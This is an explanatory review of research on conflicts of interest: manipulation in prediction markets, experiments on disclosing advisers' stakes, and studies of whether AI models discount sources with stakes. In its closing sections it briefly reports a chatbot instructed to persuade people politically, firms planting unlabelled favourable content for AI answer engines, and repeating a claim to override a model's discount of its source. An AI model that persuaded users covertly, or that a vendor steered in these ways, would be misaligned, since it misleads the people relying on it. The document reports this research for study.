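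The unpredictable part of a manipulator's trading acts much like the random orders in Kyle's model, which raise the profit from being informed. In the example above, knowing the asset's value was worth $500 on average. If the research costs $600, nobody does it, and the price stays at $50 whatever the asset is worth. If a manipulator's erratic trades then increase the standard deviation of uninformed orders from 100 shares to 150, the expected profit from research rises to $750, so somebody does it and the price comes to reflect half of what that person learns. (This treats the manipulator's orders as pure noise, which is simpler than Hanson and Oprea's model.) If somebody would have done the research anyway, the extra noise does not make the price more informative.

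More uncertainty about a bias always made a report less useful when the set of sources was fixed. In Hanson and Oprea's market, that uncertainty can make the price more accurate, because other people can respond by finding out the truth and trading on it.

### When the trader with the stake has the information

The manipulator may also know something that nobody else does. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a US health agency that runs a prediction market on the coming flu season and buys vaccine according to the final probability. A vaccine maker trading in this market may have good data on the flu, and it also profits if the final probability is high.

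Their market pays each trader for improving the forecast. A trader who moves the probability from *p* to *q* receives *b*(ln *q* − ln *p*) if the event happens and *b*(ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't, where *b* sets the size of the payments. If the amount is negative, the trader pays it. A trader with no other stake in the outcome maximizes her expected payment by moving the probability to her own estimate.

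Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the company's data imply either a 70% or a 30% chance of a widespread flu. The company trades first. A second trader, who for simplicity has no data of his own, sees the company's forecast and trades last. The company earns an extra $500 from vaccine sales if the final probability is 70% rather than 30%.

If the second trader believes whatever the company forecasts, a company with the 30% data can profit by reporting 70%, because it loses an expected $339 in the market and gains $500 outside it. But reporting 78% would cost that company an expected $524, which is more than it could gain, while the same report would cost a company with the 70% data only $17. The second trader can therefore treat 78% as proof of the 70% data. He knows why the company exaggerated and by how much, so he moves the probability back to 70%, earning an expected $17, and the final forecast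 is accurate.

This works only if the second trader knows about the company's stake. Suppose the first trader might instead be disinterested and would then report 70% on seeing the 70% data. If the second trader believes such a report, a vaccine maker with the 30% data will imitate it, since $500 is more than $339. If the second trader doubts it, he also discounts the disinterested trader's honest forecast. Chen and colleagues prove that when it is uncertain whether the outside incentive exists, and the incentive is large enough (above $339 in this example), the final price never reflects all of the information in equilibrium.

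Even if other traders are certain of the company's stake, they may not be able to infer its data from its report. For the report to be informative, it must be worth its cost to a company with favorable data but not to one without. This is always true if the two traders' information is independent, but can fail otherwise. Even when the condition holds, there are other equilibria in which the company makes the same report whatever its data show. Chen and colleagues give reasons to think the informative equilibria are more natural, but acknowledge that it is difficult to say which would occur in practice.

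Uncertainty about a trader's motive can improve the price in one model and make it worse in the other. The main reason is that in Hanson and Oprea's model, other traders can become informed and profit by correcting the price. In the flu market, nobody else can obtain the company's data, so other traders can't replace the information that is lost when the company's report is distrusted. The two results also use different standards. Hanson and Oprea show that average accuracy can rise, whereas Chen and colleagues ask whether the market uses all of the information. The hospital whose only evidence on medication notes came from the vendor's own clinicians was in the same position as the flu market, and in that position it matters a great deal whether readers know about the stake.

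### What happened when experimenters tried it

In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and Porter published a laboratory experiment in which half of the traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. Everyone knew that some traders had this incentive to raise the price, but not which ones. The traders with the bonus tried to raise the price, but the others responded by accepting trades at lower prices, and the market was as accurate as it was without the bonus. A later experiment by Oprea and colleagues added observers who had to guess the asset's value from the trading, and manipulators failed to mislead them.

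Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, suspected that these manipulators had been too weak. The manipulators bore their own trading losses, and because they shared a goal, each had a reason to leave the expensive trading to the others. So Deck and colleagues designed a test to favor the manipulator as much as possible.

In one experiment, eight traders bought and sold an asset worth either 0 or 100, over 20 periods of three minutes. Each received a private signal that was right two thirds of the time. A separate group of forecasters watched the market and invested according to which value they thought was more likely. In 16 of the 20 periods of one treatment, a manipulator joined the market. She knew the asset's true value and held four times as much money as any other trader, a third of all the cash in the market. The experimenters paid her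 only according to how much money the forecasters invested in the wrong outcome, regardless of her trading results.

Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the price that all eight signals together would justify. The correlation was 0.59 in a treatment that gave traders extra cash but had no manipulators, and 0.02 in the treatment with manipulators. Forecasters did no better than chance, and those with no previous experience did worse than chance, tending to invest in the wrong outcome. Nobody was paying the manipulators to make a trading profit, but they made one in almost 70% of their periods, so the threat of losses might not have stopped them.

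Some information survived the manipulation. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers to buy or sell, and the balance between outstanding buy and sell offers still hinted at the asset's value. The most successful forecasters relied on that balance and ignored the price. Each treatment had only one group of eight traders, so the exact correlations deserve little weight, but the experiment shows that a manipulator with enough money and no concern for losses can make a market's price unreliable.

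The largest field test, *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), involved much smaller pushes. It covered 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people at the time traded in a currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, the researchers chose at random whether to place a bet that raised the probability by 5 percentage points, place one that lowered it by 5, or do nothing. This opened a 10-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the bets, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

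Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, a third of the push had disappeared in markets with an above-median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. The push had shrunk by 47% where another forecasting site covered the same question and by 23% where none did, though that difference could be due to chance. A follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results over six days.

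These were mostly small markets, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bets, and traders can easily mistake a five-point change for news. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a push to the price lasts longer when traders treat the price itself as evidence, which points to the same explanation. The other traders could not know that a random number had determined the bet. A tag with that information would have given them a clear reason to trade against it.

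Outside experiments, it can be hard to tell a manipulator from a confident trader. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily raised Trump's odds on the exchange Polymarket. Someone who wanted to influence voters might have placed that bet, but so might someone who simply expected Trump to win, which he did.

### How raters and testers differ from traders

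A manipulator who overpays for an asset loses money once the truth comes out. But a rater on a fixed fee earns the same whether her judgment is right or wrong, and a vendor that exaggerates its product's score faces no automatic penalty. Of these experiments, the market failed most completely in the one by Deck and colleagues, whose manipulators were also closest to a vendor's position. They earned money by misleading people and bore no losses of their own.

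Traders who distort a price also attract opponents, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading against them. A rater who notices that her colleagues favor the client's model has no similar way to profit from correcting them. She can submit her own ratings, but each normally counts once, no matter how sure she is or how much work she put into it.

The prediction market PredictIt has a rule with a similar effect, which limits each trader to $850. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), casual traders bet in line with their politics, but on Kalshi, an exchange without that limit, heavy traders who don't bet that way account for most of the volume and keep the partisan difference out of the price. On PredictIt, nobody can hold a large enough position to do that. In the last month before the 2024 US election, Trump's average chance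 of winning was 53% on PredictIt and 57% to 60% on the uncapped exchanges, which turned out to be more accurate. A single election is weak evidence, since any forecast that leaned further toward the winner would look better afterward. A cap also stops one wealthy manipulator from dominating the market, an advantage that this comparison leaves out.

Markets need a settlement, too, meaning a moment when everyone learns what the asset was worth. Many preference judgments never have one. Nobody will ever announce which of two condolence letters was really better. A red-team report comes closer, since the developer can run the attack, but the tester usually risks only her time, and no rival earns money by betting that the attack will fail. (Paying raters according to how well they predict other people's answers is a separate idea, with incentive problems of its own.)

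Traders can also manipulate the result that settles their bets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines traders who move the price of an asset to win bets on it, which takes money from other bettors and makes the asset's price less informative. Polymarket announced a change to its settlement method in July 2026, after the press reported that the study had found signs of manipulation in Polymarket's Bitcoin markets. A developer that paid raters for predicting the verdict of a later expert review would face the same risk if the raters or their employers could influence the experts.

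Tags discourage informed traders in Glosten and Milgrom's market, but this is less of a worry in evaluation. The informed trader leaves because she profits only while the market maker can't identify her. In the hospital example, the vendor pays the clinicians the same salary whether or not their reports are tagged. But a vendor that hopes to profit from unnoticed favoritism may withdraw its staff once the tags appear, and the hospital would then lose whatever they knew.

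Tagging also does less for a vendor's credibility than the flu example might suggest. The vaccine maker could prove that it had the favorable data only because it would have lost far more money on an exaggerated forecast without that data. A vendor that only submits a score has no comparable way to back its claim, and tagging the score leaves the hospital to guess how much to discount it. The vendor could put money behind its claim, for instance by agreeing to pay the hospital for every error in medication notes above the rate it reported. This promise would cost the vendor little if its reported rate was accurate and much more if the rate was too low, provided that someone else counts the errors.

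## What happens when people are told about a conflict of interest?

A stake tag leaves readers to decide how much to discount a report. Researchers have tested how well people do this, usually by pairing them with advisors who earn more by misleading them. Such an advisor has a *conflict of interest*, and telling the person being advised about it is called *disclosure*. In some of the best-known experiments, disclosure left the people being advised worse off, largely because advisors gave worse advice when they knew the person would learn of the conflict.

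### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of the coins in six jars. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The 147 students were either advisors or estimators. Advisors examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read one advisor's written suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, less for a bigger miss, and nothing if they were off by more than $5.

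One group of advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. For half of these conflicted advisors, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion with details of how the advisor was paid.

| Mean, in dollars | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
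|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Advice | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Gap between advice and estimate | 3.61 | 5.17 | 7.64 |
| Estimator's absolute error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00 and the gap between advice and estimate by $2.47. Estimators discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The increases in the advice and in the estimators' error were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large, but the increases in the gap and in the estimates were not. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

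The estimators' error was about the same with a hidden conflict as with aligned pay, but this doesn't mean the hidden conflict was harmless. Nearly everyone undervalued the coins, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth by accident. Cain therefore also measured errors against what advisors with aligned pay privately thought the jars were worth. By that standard, the mean error was $3.41 with aligned pay, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

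The average estimate under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right by the same accident, even though these estimators made the largest errors. Some discounted far too much and others hardly at all, so their errors largely cancelled out. The accurate average didn't help individual estimators, who each had only their own answer to rely on.

### The house-price follow-up

Critics could say that the estimators had too little information to protect themselves, and that discounting the advice often made their estimates less accurate. A second experiment, with 261 people, addressed both problems by using four houses near the university that had sold for $175,000 to $200,384. Estimators received a photograph, a map and details such as floor area, and could study them for as long as they liked. Advisors also had tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes. Each estimator kept the same advisor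 for all four houses, so a bad advisor could lose credibility. Advisors wrote out the disclosure by hand.

Conflicted advisors suggested $236,138 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Their private estimates were about the same in both cases, at just under $204,000. This time disclosure did make estimators discount the advice significantly more, by about $14,000, but the advice had gone up by about $19,000. The estimators' own estimates rose by about $8,000, which was not significant, and their pay fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 a house. When advisors with aligned pay disclosed that fact, it made no difference to anything Cain measured.

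In both experiments, participants learned the true values of earlier items partway through, but this didn't noticeably help. However, there were only a few rounds, and Cain acknowledges that estimators might have learned to discount properly over a longer period.

### Why disclosure makes advice worse

Cain and colleagues proposed two causes. In *strategic exaggeration*, an advisor expects the recipient to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate, as source B did earlier when it added 3 points in response to a 3-point correction. In *moral licensing*, an advisor who has been holding back out of concern for the recipient no longer feels obliged to, because the recipient has had fair warning.

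A vendor with no scruples might exaggerate strategically, since this requires only that the source expects readers to discount what it says. Moral licensing is more of a risk with conscientious sources, such as the clinicians in the hospital case, because it depends on having some scruples. Neither can happen if the source doesn't know that the reader will see a tag.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments on both mechanisms. Moral licensing is any case in which good behavior seems to excuse bad behavior afterward. The wider evidence for it is mixed, and many online studies have failed to reproduce it. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, links the strength of the effect to whether other people are watching. A rater working alone at a computer may therefore be less prone to it than an advisor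 who hands a form to a client.

Cain points out that disclosure can't make advice worse if the advice is already as biased as it can be. A vendor that gives its own product full marks on every test has no room to exaggerate, so tagging its scores can only help. A rater who picks the better of two answers can't overstate how much better it is, but can still pick the favored model more often. The hospital's clinicians chose A 80% of the time, so they could still have chosen it more often.

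### Why readers discount too little

People find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it, even if they know it is worthless, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, and for each one suggested an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted their answer to be too high, and others that it came from a person who wanted it to be too low. The rest read either that the number was random or that its source might have been pushing them one way or the other. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

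In the 2011 paper, Cain and colleagues report that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side, with the contrast made explicit, remedied their failure to discount the biased advice enough. The hospital could do the same by printing the independent clinicians' choices next to those of the vendor's staff.

People may also follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh. In each pair, an advisor recommended one of two prize lotteries to a chooser, who could read the full list of prizes before deciding. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred lottery A. Advisors with a conflict of interest, however, won a prize of their own only if the chooser took B. The share of choosers who took B was 42% when the conflict was hidden and 76% when the advisor disclosed it.

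Advisors recommended B somewhat more often under disclosure, but the increase was not significant and doesn't explain the result. Even among choosers whose advisor recommended B, the share who took it rose from 53% to 81% with disclosure. These choosers trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the advisor and more discomfort about refusing. The disclosure worked like a request for a favor, because both people then knew that the advisor would lose out if the chooser refused.

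Sah and colleagues found that the pressure eased if a third party made the disclosure, if the advisor and chooser didn't both know about it, or if choosers could decide in private or change their minds later. Someone reading a file of tagged ratings usually decides in private and never meets the raters, so the pressure should have little effect. It could have more effect in a meeting where the vendor's clinicians present their own findings to the purchasing manager.

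### When disclosure helps

In all of these experiments, the advisors could not avoid their conflicts of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when they can. Advisors knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and advised people who had seen only a small corner of it. When advisors could not avoid the conflict, disclosure again backfired, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92.

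In the next experiment, advisors could choose to be paid for the recipient's accuracy instead. Mandatory disclosure cut the share who accepted the conflicted pay from 63% to 33%. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of recipients who came within 10 dots of the right number rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, 39% of advisors accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was mandatory, and 23% when it was voluntary but the recipient would learn if the advisor had declined to disclose.

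Disclosure helped because advisors gave up their conflicts of interest, so the benefit depends on whether a source can do that. An AI company that has to publish who paid for a safety test could hire a tester whose fee doesn't depend on the result. But an employee can't easily leave their job, and an AI judge can't change which model family it belongs to.

Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias even when the conflict remains. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) describe three such findings. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when recipients received feedback and advisors could build reputations, Church and Kuang when recipients could penalize bad advice, and Sah in medical settings with a strong norm of putting patients first.

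Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying too easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt's advisors knew the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback often exposed advice that had to be deliberately false. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an advisor who had given bad advice was certain to be penalized if the recipient requested a penalty. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug usually has a plausible medical reason, may sincerely believe it, and is hard to prove wrong. Cain has a stake in this dispute because he co-authored the original experiments, but readers can check the argument against the published designs.

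In Sah and Loewenstein's dot experiment, advisors knew the exact number of dots, and recipients knew that they knew it, so inflated advice was plainly a lie. Disclosure still backfired, but the advisors dealt with each recipient only once and never had to face someone who had found out the truth. The chance of being caught therefore seems to matter more than whether the source is lying or sincerely mistaken.

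If so, disclosure should work better for red-team reports than for matters of taste such as the condolence letters, because a tester caught exaggerating would be trusted less the next time.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that reputation worked better without disclosure. In their experiment, advisors estimated the value of two jars of coins for clients. Each client chose an advisor, picked a jar, and then gave the advisor up to five stars for later clients to see. An advisor earned 75 cents whenever a client chose her and another 50 cents if the client picked Jar A.

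Without disclosure, advisors did not systematically favor Jar A, but with disclosure they valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was Jar A than when it was Jar B. Clients didn't become more wary of Jar A, and given the same valuations they were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose it. Clients gave advisors similar ratings whether or not they knew of the conflict.

The extra bias was small, at about 3% of an average jar's value, and the experiment had only 72 participants. The conflict of interest was also small, because advisors earned most of their money by being chosen. Deck and Tracy say reputation might not restrain advisors with more to gain from bias. Clients also learned only roughly what the rejected jar was worth, which made favoritism hard to detect. This difficulty may explain why disclosure did harm here but helped in Koch and Schmidt's experiment.

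### Doctors and peer reviewers

Doctors and scientists read conflict-of-interest statements as part of their work. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) describes a randomized study by Kesselheim and colleagues in which 269 physicians read summaries of trials of three fictional drugs. The summaries varied in the trial's rigor and in whether they named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or nobody as the funder. The physicians trusted industry-funded trials less, and they were twice as likely to prescribe drugs from NIH-funded trials, according to Becker's ASC's *Physicians Don't Trust Studies Funded by Pharmaceutical Companies*.

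Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the physicians marked down high-quality and low-quality industry trials by similar amounts. This worried his team, who argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* replies that some discount may be rational, because a summary can't reveal withheld data or unpublished failures, though nobody knows how large the discount should be. If rigorous methods limit the sponsor's influence, the discount should be smaller for more rigorous trials.

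Other doctors have barely reacted to the same kind of information. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomized trial, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a fictional drug trial much the same whether or not they saw that industry had funded it, in striking contrast to the attitudes they expressed toward the industry.

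The largest test, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), followed 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at the Annals of Emergency Medicine. For each manuscript, some reviewers received the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and others did not. None of the reviewers knew who the authors were.

On a five-point scale, reviewers who saw the conflict-of-interest statements gave an average overall score of 2.74, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so reviewers who saw the statements were slightly more favorable, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points almost every time, and editors at the journal had said a smaller difference wouldn't change their decisions.

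Of the reviewers who had received the information and answered a later survey, 78% remembered seeing it, so most hadn't simply overlooked it. Reviewers considered conflicts important and strongly believed that they could correct for them, but the journal had given them no guidance on how to do so. When the researchers asked reviewers what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, their answers were almost identical to their actual scores.

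The trial is weaker evidence about conflicts that clearly favor a particular result. Of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict, only 115 involved commercial funding, while 140 involved government money, which doesn't obviously favor any result. For the commercially funded manuscripts alone, the trial can't rule out a drop of about a quarter of a point. John and colleagues also suggest why invented summaries can produce larger effects. Doctors in those studies often read several in a row with different funders, which draws attention to the funding, and they know they are supposed to distrust industry.

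### Warnings about a persuasive AI

A recent experiment used an AI model in place of the human advisor. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a warning that a chatbot can be instructed to persuade people and may present information selectively. Across two studies, such warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

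In the second study, a third group also learned which way the chatbot would argue. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and the more specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People could probably tell which way the chatbot was arguing after a reply or two. Each estimate had a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the added detail. Knowing the direction may matter more to someone who sees only a score, which gives no such clue.

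The warnings changed what participants knew but not the chatbot's task. This may be why they worked better than disclosure did in the coin and house experiments, where advisors also reacted to the disclosure. Halving the effect of an argument isn't always an improvement, though. Most questions in the chatbot experiment had no agreed right answer, so it can't show whether people's views became more accurate, or whether the same warning would make them resist a chatbot that was correct.

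### Telling the reader compared with correcting the report

In the coin and house experiments, the estimators had to choose their own discounts, without a calculated correction, and the advisors knew whether the estimators would learn of the conflict. Cain's figures for the house experiment allow a rough comparison with what simple subtraction would have achieved. The typical errors in the table combine the average error with the spread between people, using each person's average over the four houses.

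| Typical error | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice as given | $58,000 | $85,000 |
| Estimators' own judgment | $45,000 | $59,000 |
| Subtract the advisors' average error | $36,000 | $56,000 |

With disclosure, the estimators did nearly as well on their own as they would have by subtracting the average exaggeration from the advice, so their main problem was the advice itself. Disclosure made advisors exaggerate more on average and differ more in how much they exaggerated, and subtracting the average can't remove those differences. Even after an ideal subtraction, advice given with disclosure would have been less accurate than the estimates of people who didn't know about the conflict.

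The most accurate option in the table is to subtract the average error from advice given without disclosure. No experimenter tested this, and the figure somewhat overstates its accuracy because the average was calculated from the same advice it corrects. The figure also applies only if advisors don't find out about the subtraction and adapt to it.

These experiments give us reason to doubt that readers will discount correctly when a tag gives them no figure to use, and to expect some sources to exaggerate more when they know about the tag. They are much weaker evidence against recording the stake. A hospital with a shared batch of documents could use the tags to give the purchasing manager a corrected figure. Without such a batch, the manager would be like the journal's reviewers, who knew about the conflicts but couldn't tell how much they mattered.

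## Do AI systems discount a source when told of its stake?

The hospital's purchasing manager may never read the tagged reports herself, because an AI model can read them first and give her a summary. Many other readers are in her position. AI judges score outputs, research agents gather documents and weigh them, and the 2026 edition of the AI conference AAAI attached an AI-generated review to each of the 22,977 papers it fully reviewed, as Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) note in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*. A stake tag helps these readers only if the model discounts the tagged report by roughly the right amount. (An AI judge may also have a stake of its own, which is a separate problem.)

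Sources often carry no label disclosing their stake. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that write favorable blog posts and reviews for a client and place them on sites that AI answer engines often cite. The material isn't marked as advertising, so a model has to infer the stake from the text.

### How a rational listener would discount advice

To judge whether models discount sensibly, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared them with a mathematical description of a rational listener, which Oktar and colleagues had developed to study people. It begins with the speaker, who chooses what to say according to a combined reward:

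R = λ × R(listener) + (1 − λ) × R(speaker).

The two rewards are what each person gains if the listener follows the advice. The weight λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The higher the combined reward, the more likely the speaker is to give that advice. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer whether the product is good, comparing how likely the same advice would have been if the product were good and if it were bad.

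Suppose an adviser recommends an AI assistant to the hospital. The assistant is equally likely to be good, worth 1 to the hospital, or bad, worth −1. Some advisers earn a commission, also worth 1, if the hospital buys. Let the probability of a recommendation be σ(4R), where σ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula.

For a mostly selfish adviser on commission, with λ = 0.25, R is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 if the assistant is good, and the adviser recommends it with probability 0.98. If the assistant is bad, R is −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, and the probability is still 0.88. The recommendation therefore raises the chance that the assistant is good from 50% to only 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.88), or 53%.

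| Chance that a recommended assistant is good | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly benevolent adviser (λ = 0.75) | 95% | 89% |
| Mostly selfish adviser (λ = 0.25) | 73% | 53% |

The commission lowers the benevolent adviser's credibility by 6 points and the selfish adviser's by 20, so a tag that records only the commission leaves out whether the adviser is benevolent or selfish, which the reader also needs to know. Advice is more informative when it goes against the speaker's own interest. If the selfish adviser on commission tells the hospital not to buy, the chance that the assistant is good falls to 13%, compared with 27% if the same adviser had no commission.

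*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) applies similar reasoning to arguments of different strengths. Listeners assume that a speaker who wants to persuade them will use the best evidence available, so a weak argument can count against the speaker's own case.

The speaker in this description expects the listener to take advice literally. The description therefore fits an adviser who hasn't adapted to being discounted, unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, who exaggerated more when their stake was disclosed.

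### From simple cases to real advertisements

In the simplest of three experiments by Wu and colleagues, a model estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a distorted image contained. The model then saw a number from a player with an easier image. Sometimes this was advice, which the player could falsify, and sometimes it was the player's real answer, which the model had "spied" on. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both shifted their estimates further toward spied answers than toward advice, as people do. They also shifted further when the two players shared their rewards than when they competed. But when the models reasoned in writing first, they usually moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, whereas people moved little more than a third.

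The second experiment varied the stake directly. A romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbor or a stranger recommended something, such as a credit card, and earned one of four amounts for it, from nothing to $1,000. Each model rated the offer for all 16 combinations. It also rated how much each person cared about the listener and how attractive each payment was. The researchers put these last two ratings into the rational listener's formula and compared the results with the model's ratings of the offers.

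| Models | Correlation with the rational listener | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3-70B | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning models) | 0.32 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.87 |
| Three small open models | 0.29 to 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.70 |

DeepSeek-R1 did worst of the reasoning models, largely because its correlation with the rational listener fell from 0.79 when it received the advice itself to −0.14 when it helped a user who had received it.

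A high correlation means that the ratings rise and fall together, not that the discounts are large enough. A model that applied a tenth of the proper discount to every speaker would still have a correlation of 1. Agreement with people isn't a demanding standard either, because people discounted advice poorly in the disclosure experiments. Each model also saw all 16 speakers in one conversation, which made the stakes hard to miss.

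The third experiment used 300 randomly chosen sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated each product's quality, how good the deal was for the channel, and how trustworthy the channel was. The correlations with the rational listener fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. The models generally fit the rational listener better on the shortest transcripts than on the longest, which suggests that other details in the text drew attention away from the stake.

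When the researchers told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the average correlation across 12 combinations of model and prompt rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The best result was 0.31, and the improvement was statistically significant in eight of the 12.

These low figures probably overstate the failure. Every channel in the sample had a sponsor, so the stakes varied much less than they did between $0 and $1,000, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. A model might also have judged a product by what the presenter said about its features, which the formula ignores. The experiment had no independent measure of product quality, so it can't show whether ratings closer to the formula would have been more accurate.

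Newer models have replaced all of those tested in these experiments. The poor results for reasoning models come from some of the earliest ones and are weak evidence about current ones.

### Models can recognize a fact about a source and ignore it

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six somewhat later models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, though these too have successors. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. One of the sources was an analyst, and an index measured how far the model relied on that analyst. The index is 0 if the model's estimate equals the average of the other three sources' figures and 1 if it equals the analyst's figure.

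Remarks disclosing the analyst's conflict of interest slightly increased reliance on the analyst, raising the index by 0.018 across all the conversations. When nobody agreed with the analyst, a plausible description of the analyst's method, with matching statistics, raised the index by 0.445 on average. In one version, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst gave 49%. In that case, the disclosure would move the estimate by about 0.6 percentage points and the description by about 15.

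The remarks only hinted at a stake, so this doesn't test explicit stake tags. One was "Same model I built when I sourced them", meaning the analyst had brought the company to the investors and so had a reason to defend it. Another was that the analyst's model had predicted an earlier disease surge before the official system did, which sounds more like a credential than a conflict. Pradhan and Goley also attached such remarks to two other sources, so the small increase isn't good evidence that disclosing a stake makes a source more persuasive.

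The models seem to have overlooked most of the hints. The analyst gave such a hint in half of the experiment's conditions, but one of the researchers read 100 randomly chosen samples of the models' written reasoning and found only three that noted a conflict of interest.

A model can also ignore information that it has understood. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models pairs of contradictory reports from sources with different track records. In separate requests, the models identified the source with the better record and chose which report to support. The researchers then swapped the records and measured how much the choices changed. If a model always chose the report from the source with the better record, its rate of choosing a given report would change by 100 percentage points.

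| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

GPT-6 Sol made full use of sources' track records, which the older GPT-5.4 had almost ignored, but Qwen3.8-27B used them no more than its two predecessors did. Track records and stakes are different, but both are facts about a source. Asking a model whether it has noticed a stake tag would not reveal whether the tag affects its conclusions.

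Repeating a claim can undo any discount a model applies to its source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open-weight models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. A vendor could therefore make a model give its claim more weight by having a hundred employees report the same thing, even though their shared bias means the later reports add almost no evidence.

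### Stating the motive outright

Models respond to some explicit tags. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), AI shopping agents were less likely to choose a product marked "Sponsored" and much more likely to choose one marked "Overall Pick". The "Sponsored" tag is close to a stake tag, since it shows that the seller paid for the product's position. The result doesn't show whether the agents were right to avoid sponsored products, because sellers of good products may advertise too.

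A tag may have to spell out the motive, because models tend to rate selfish or malicious motives lower than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about a doctor who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for services never provided. Four recent Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1, rated the doctor's motives on a six-point scale. Their ratings were lower than people's by 0.1 to 1.5 points for self-interest and by 0.1 to 1.7 points for a wish to harm the colleague.

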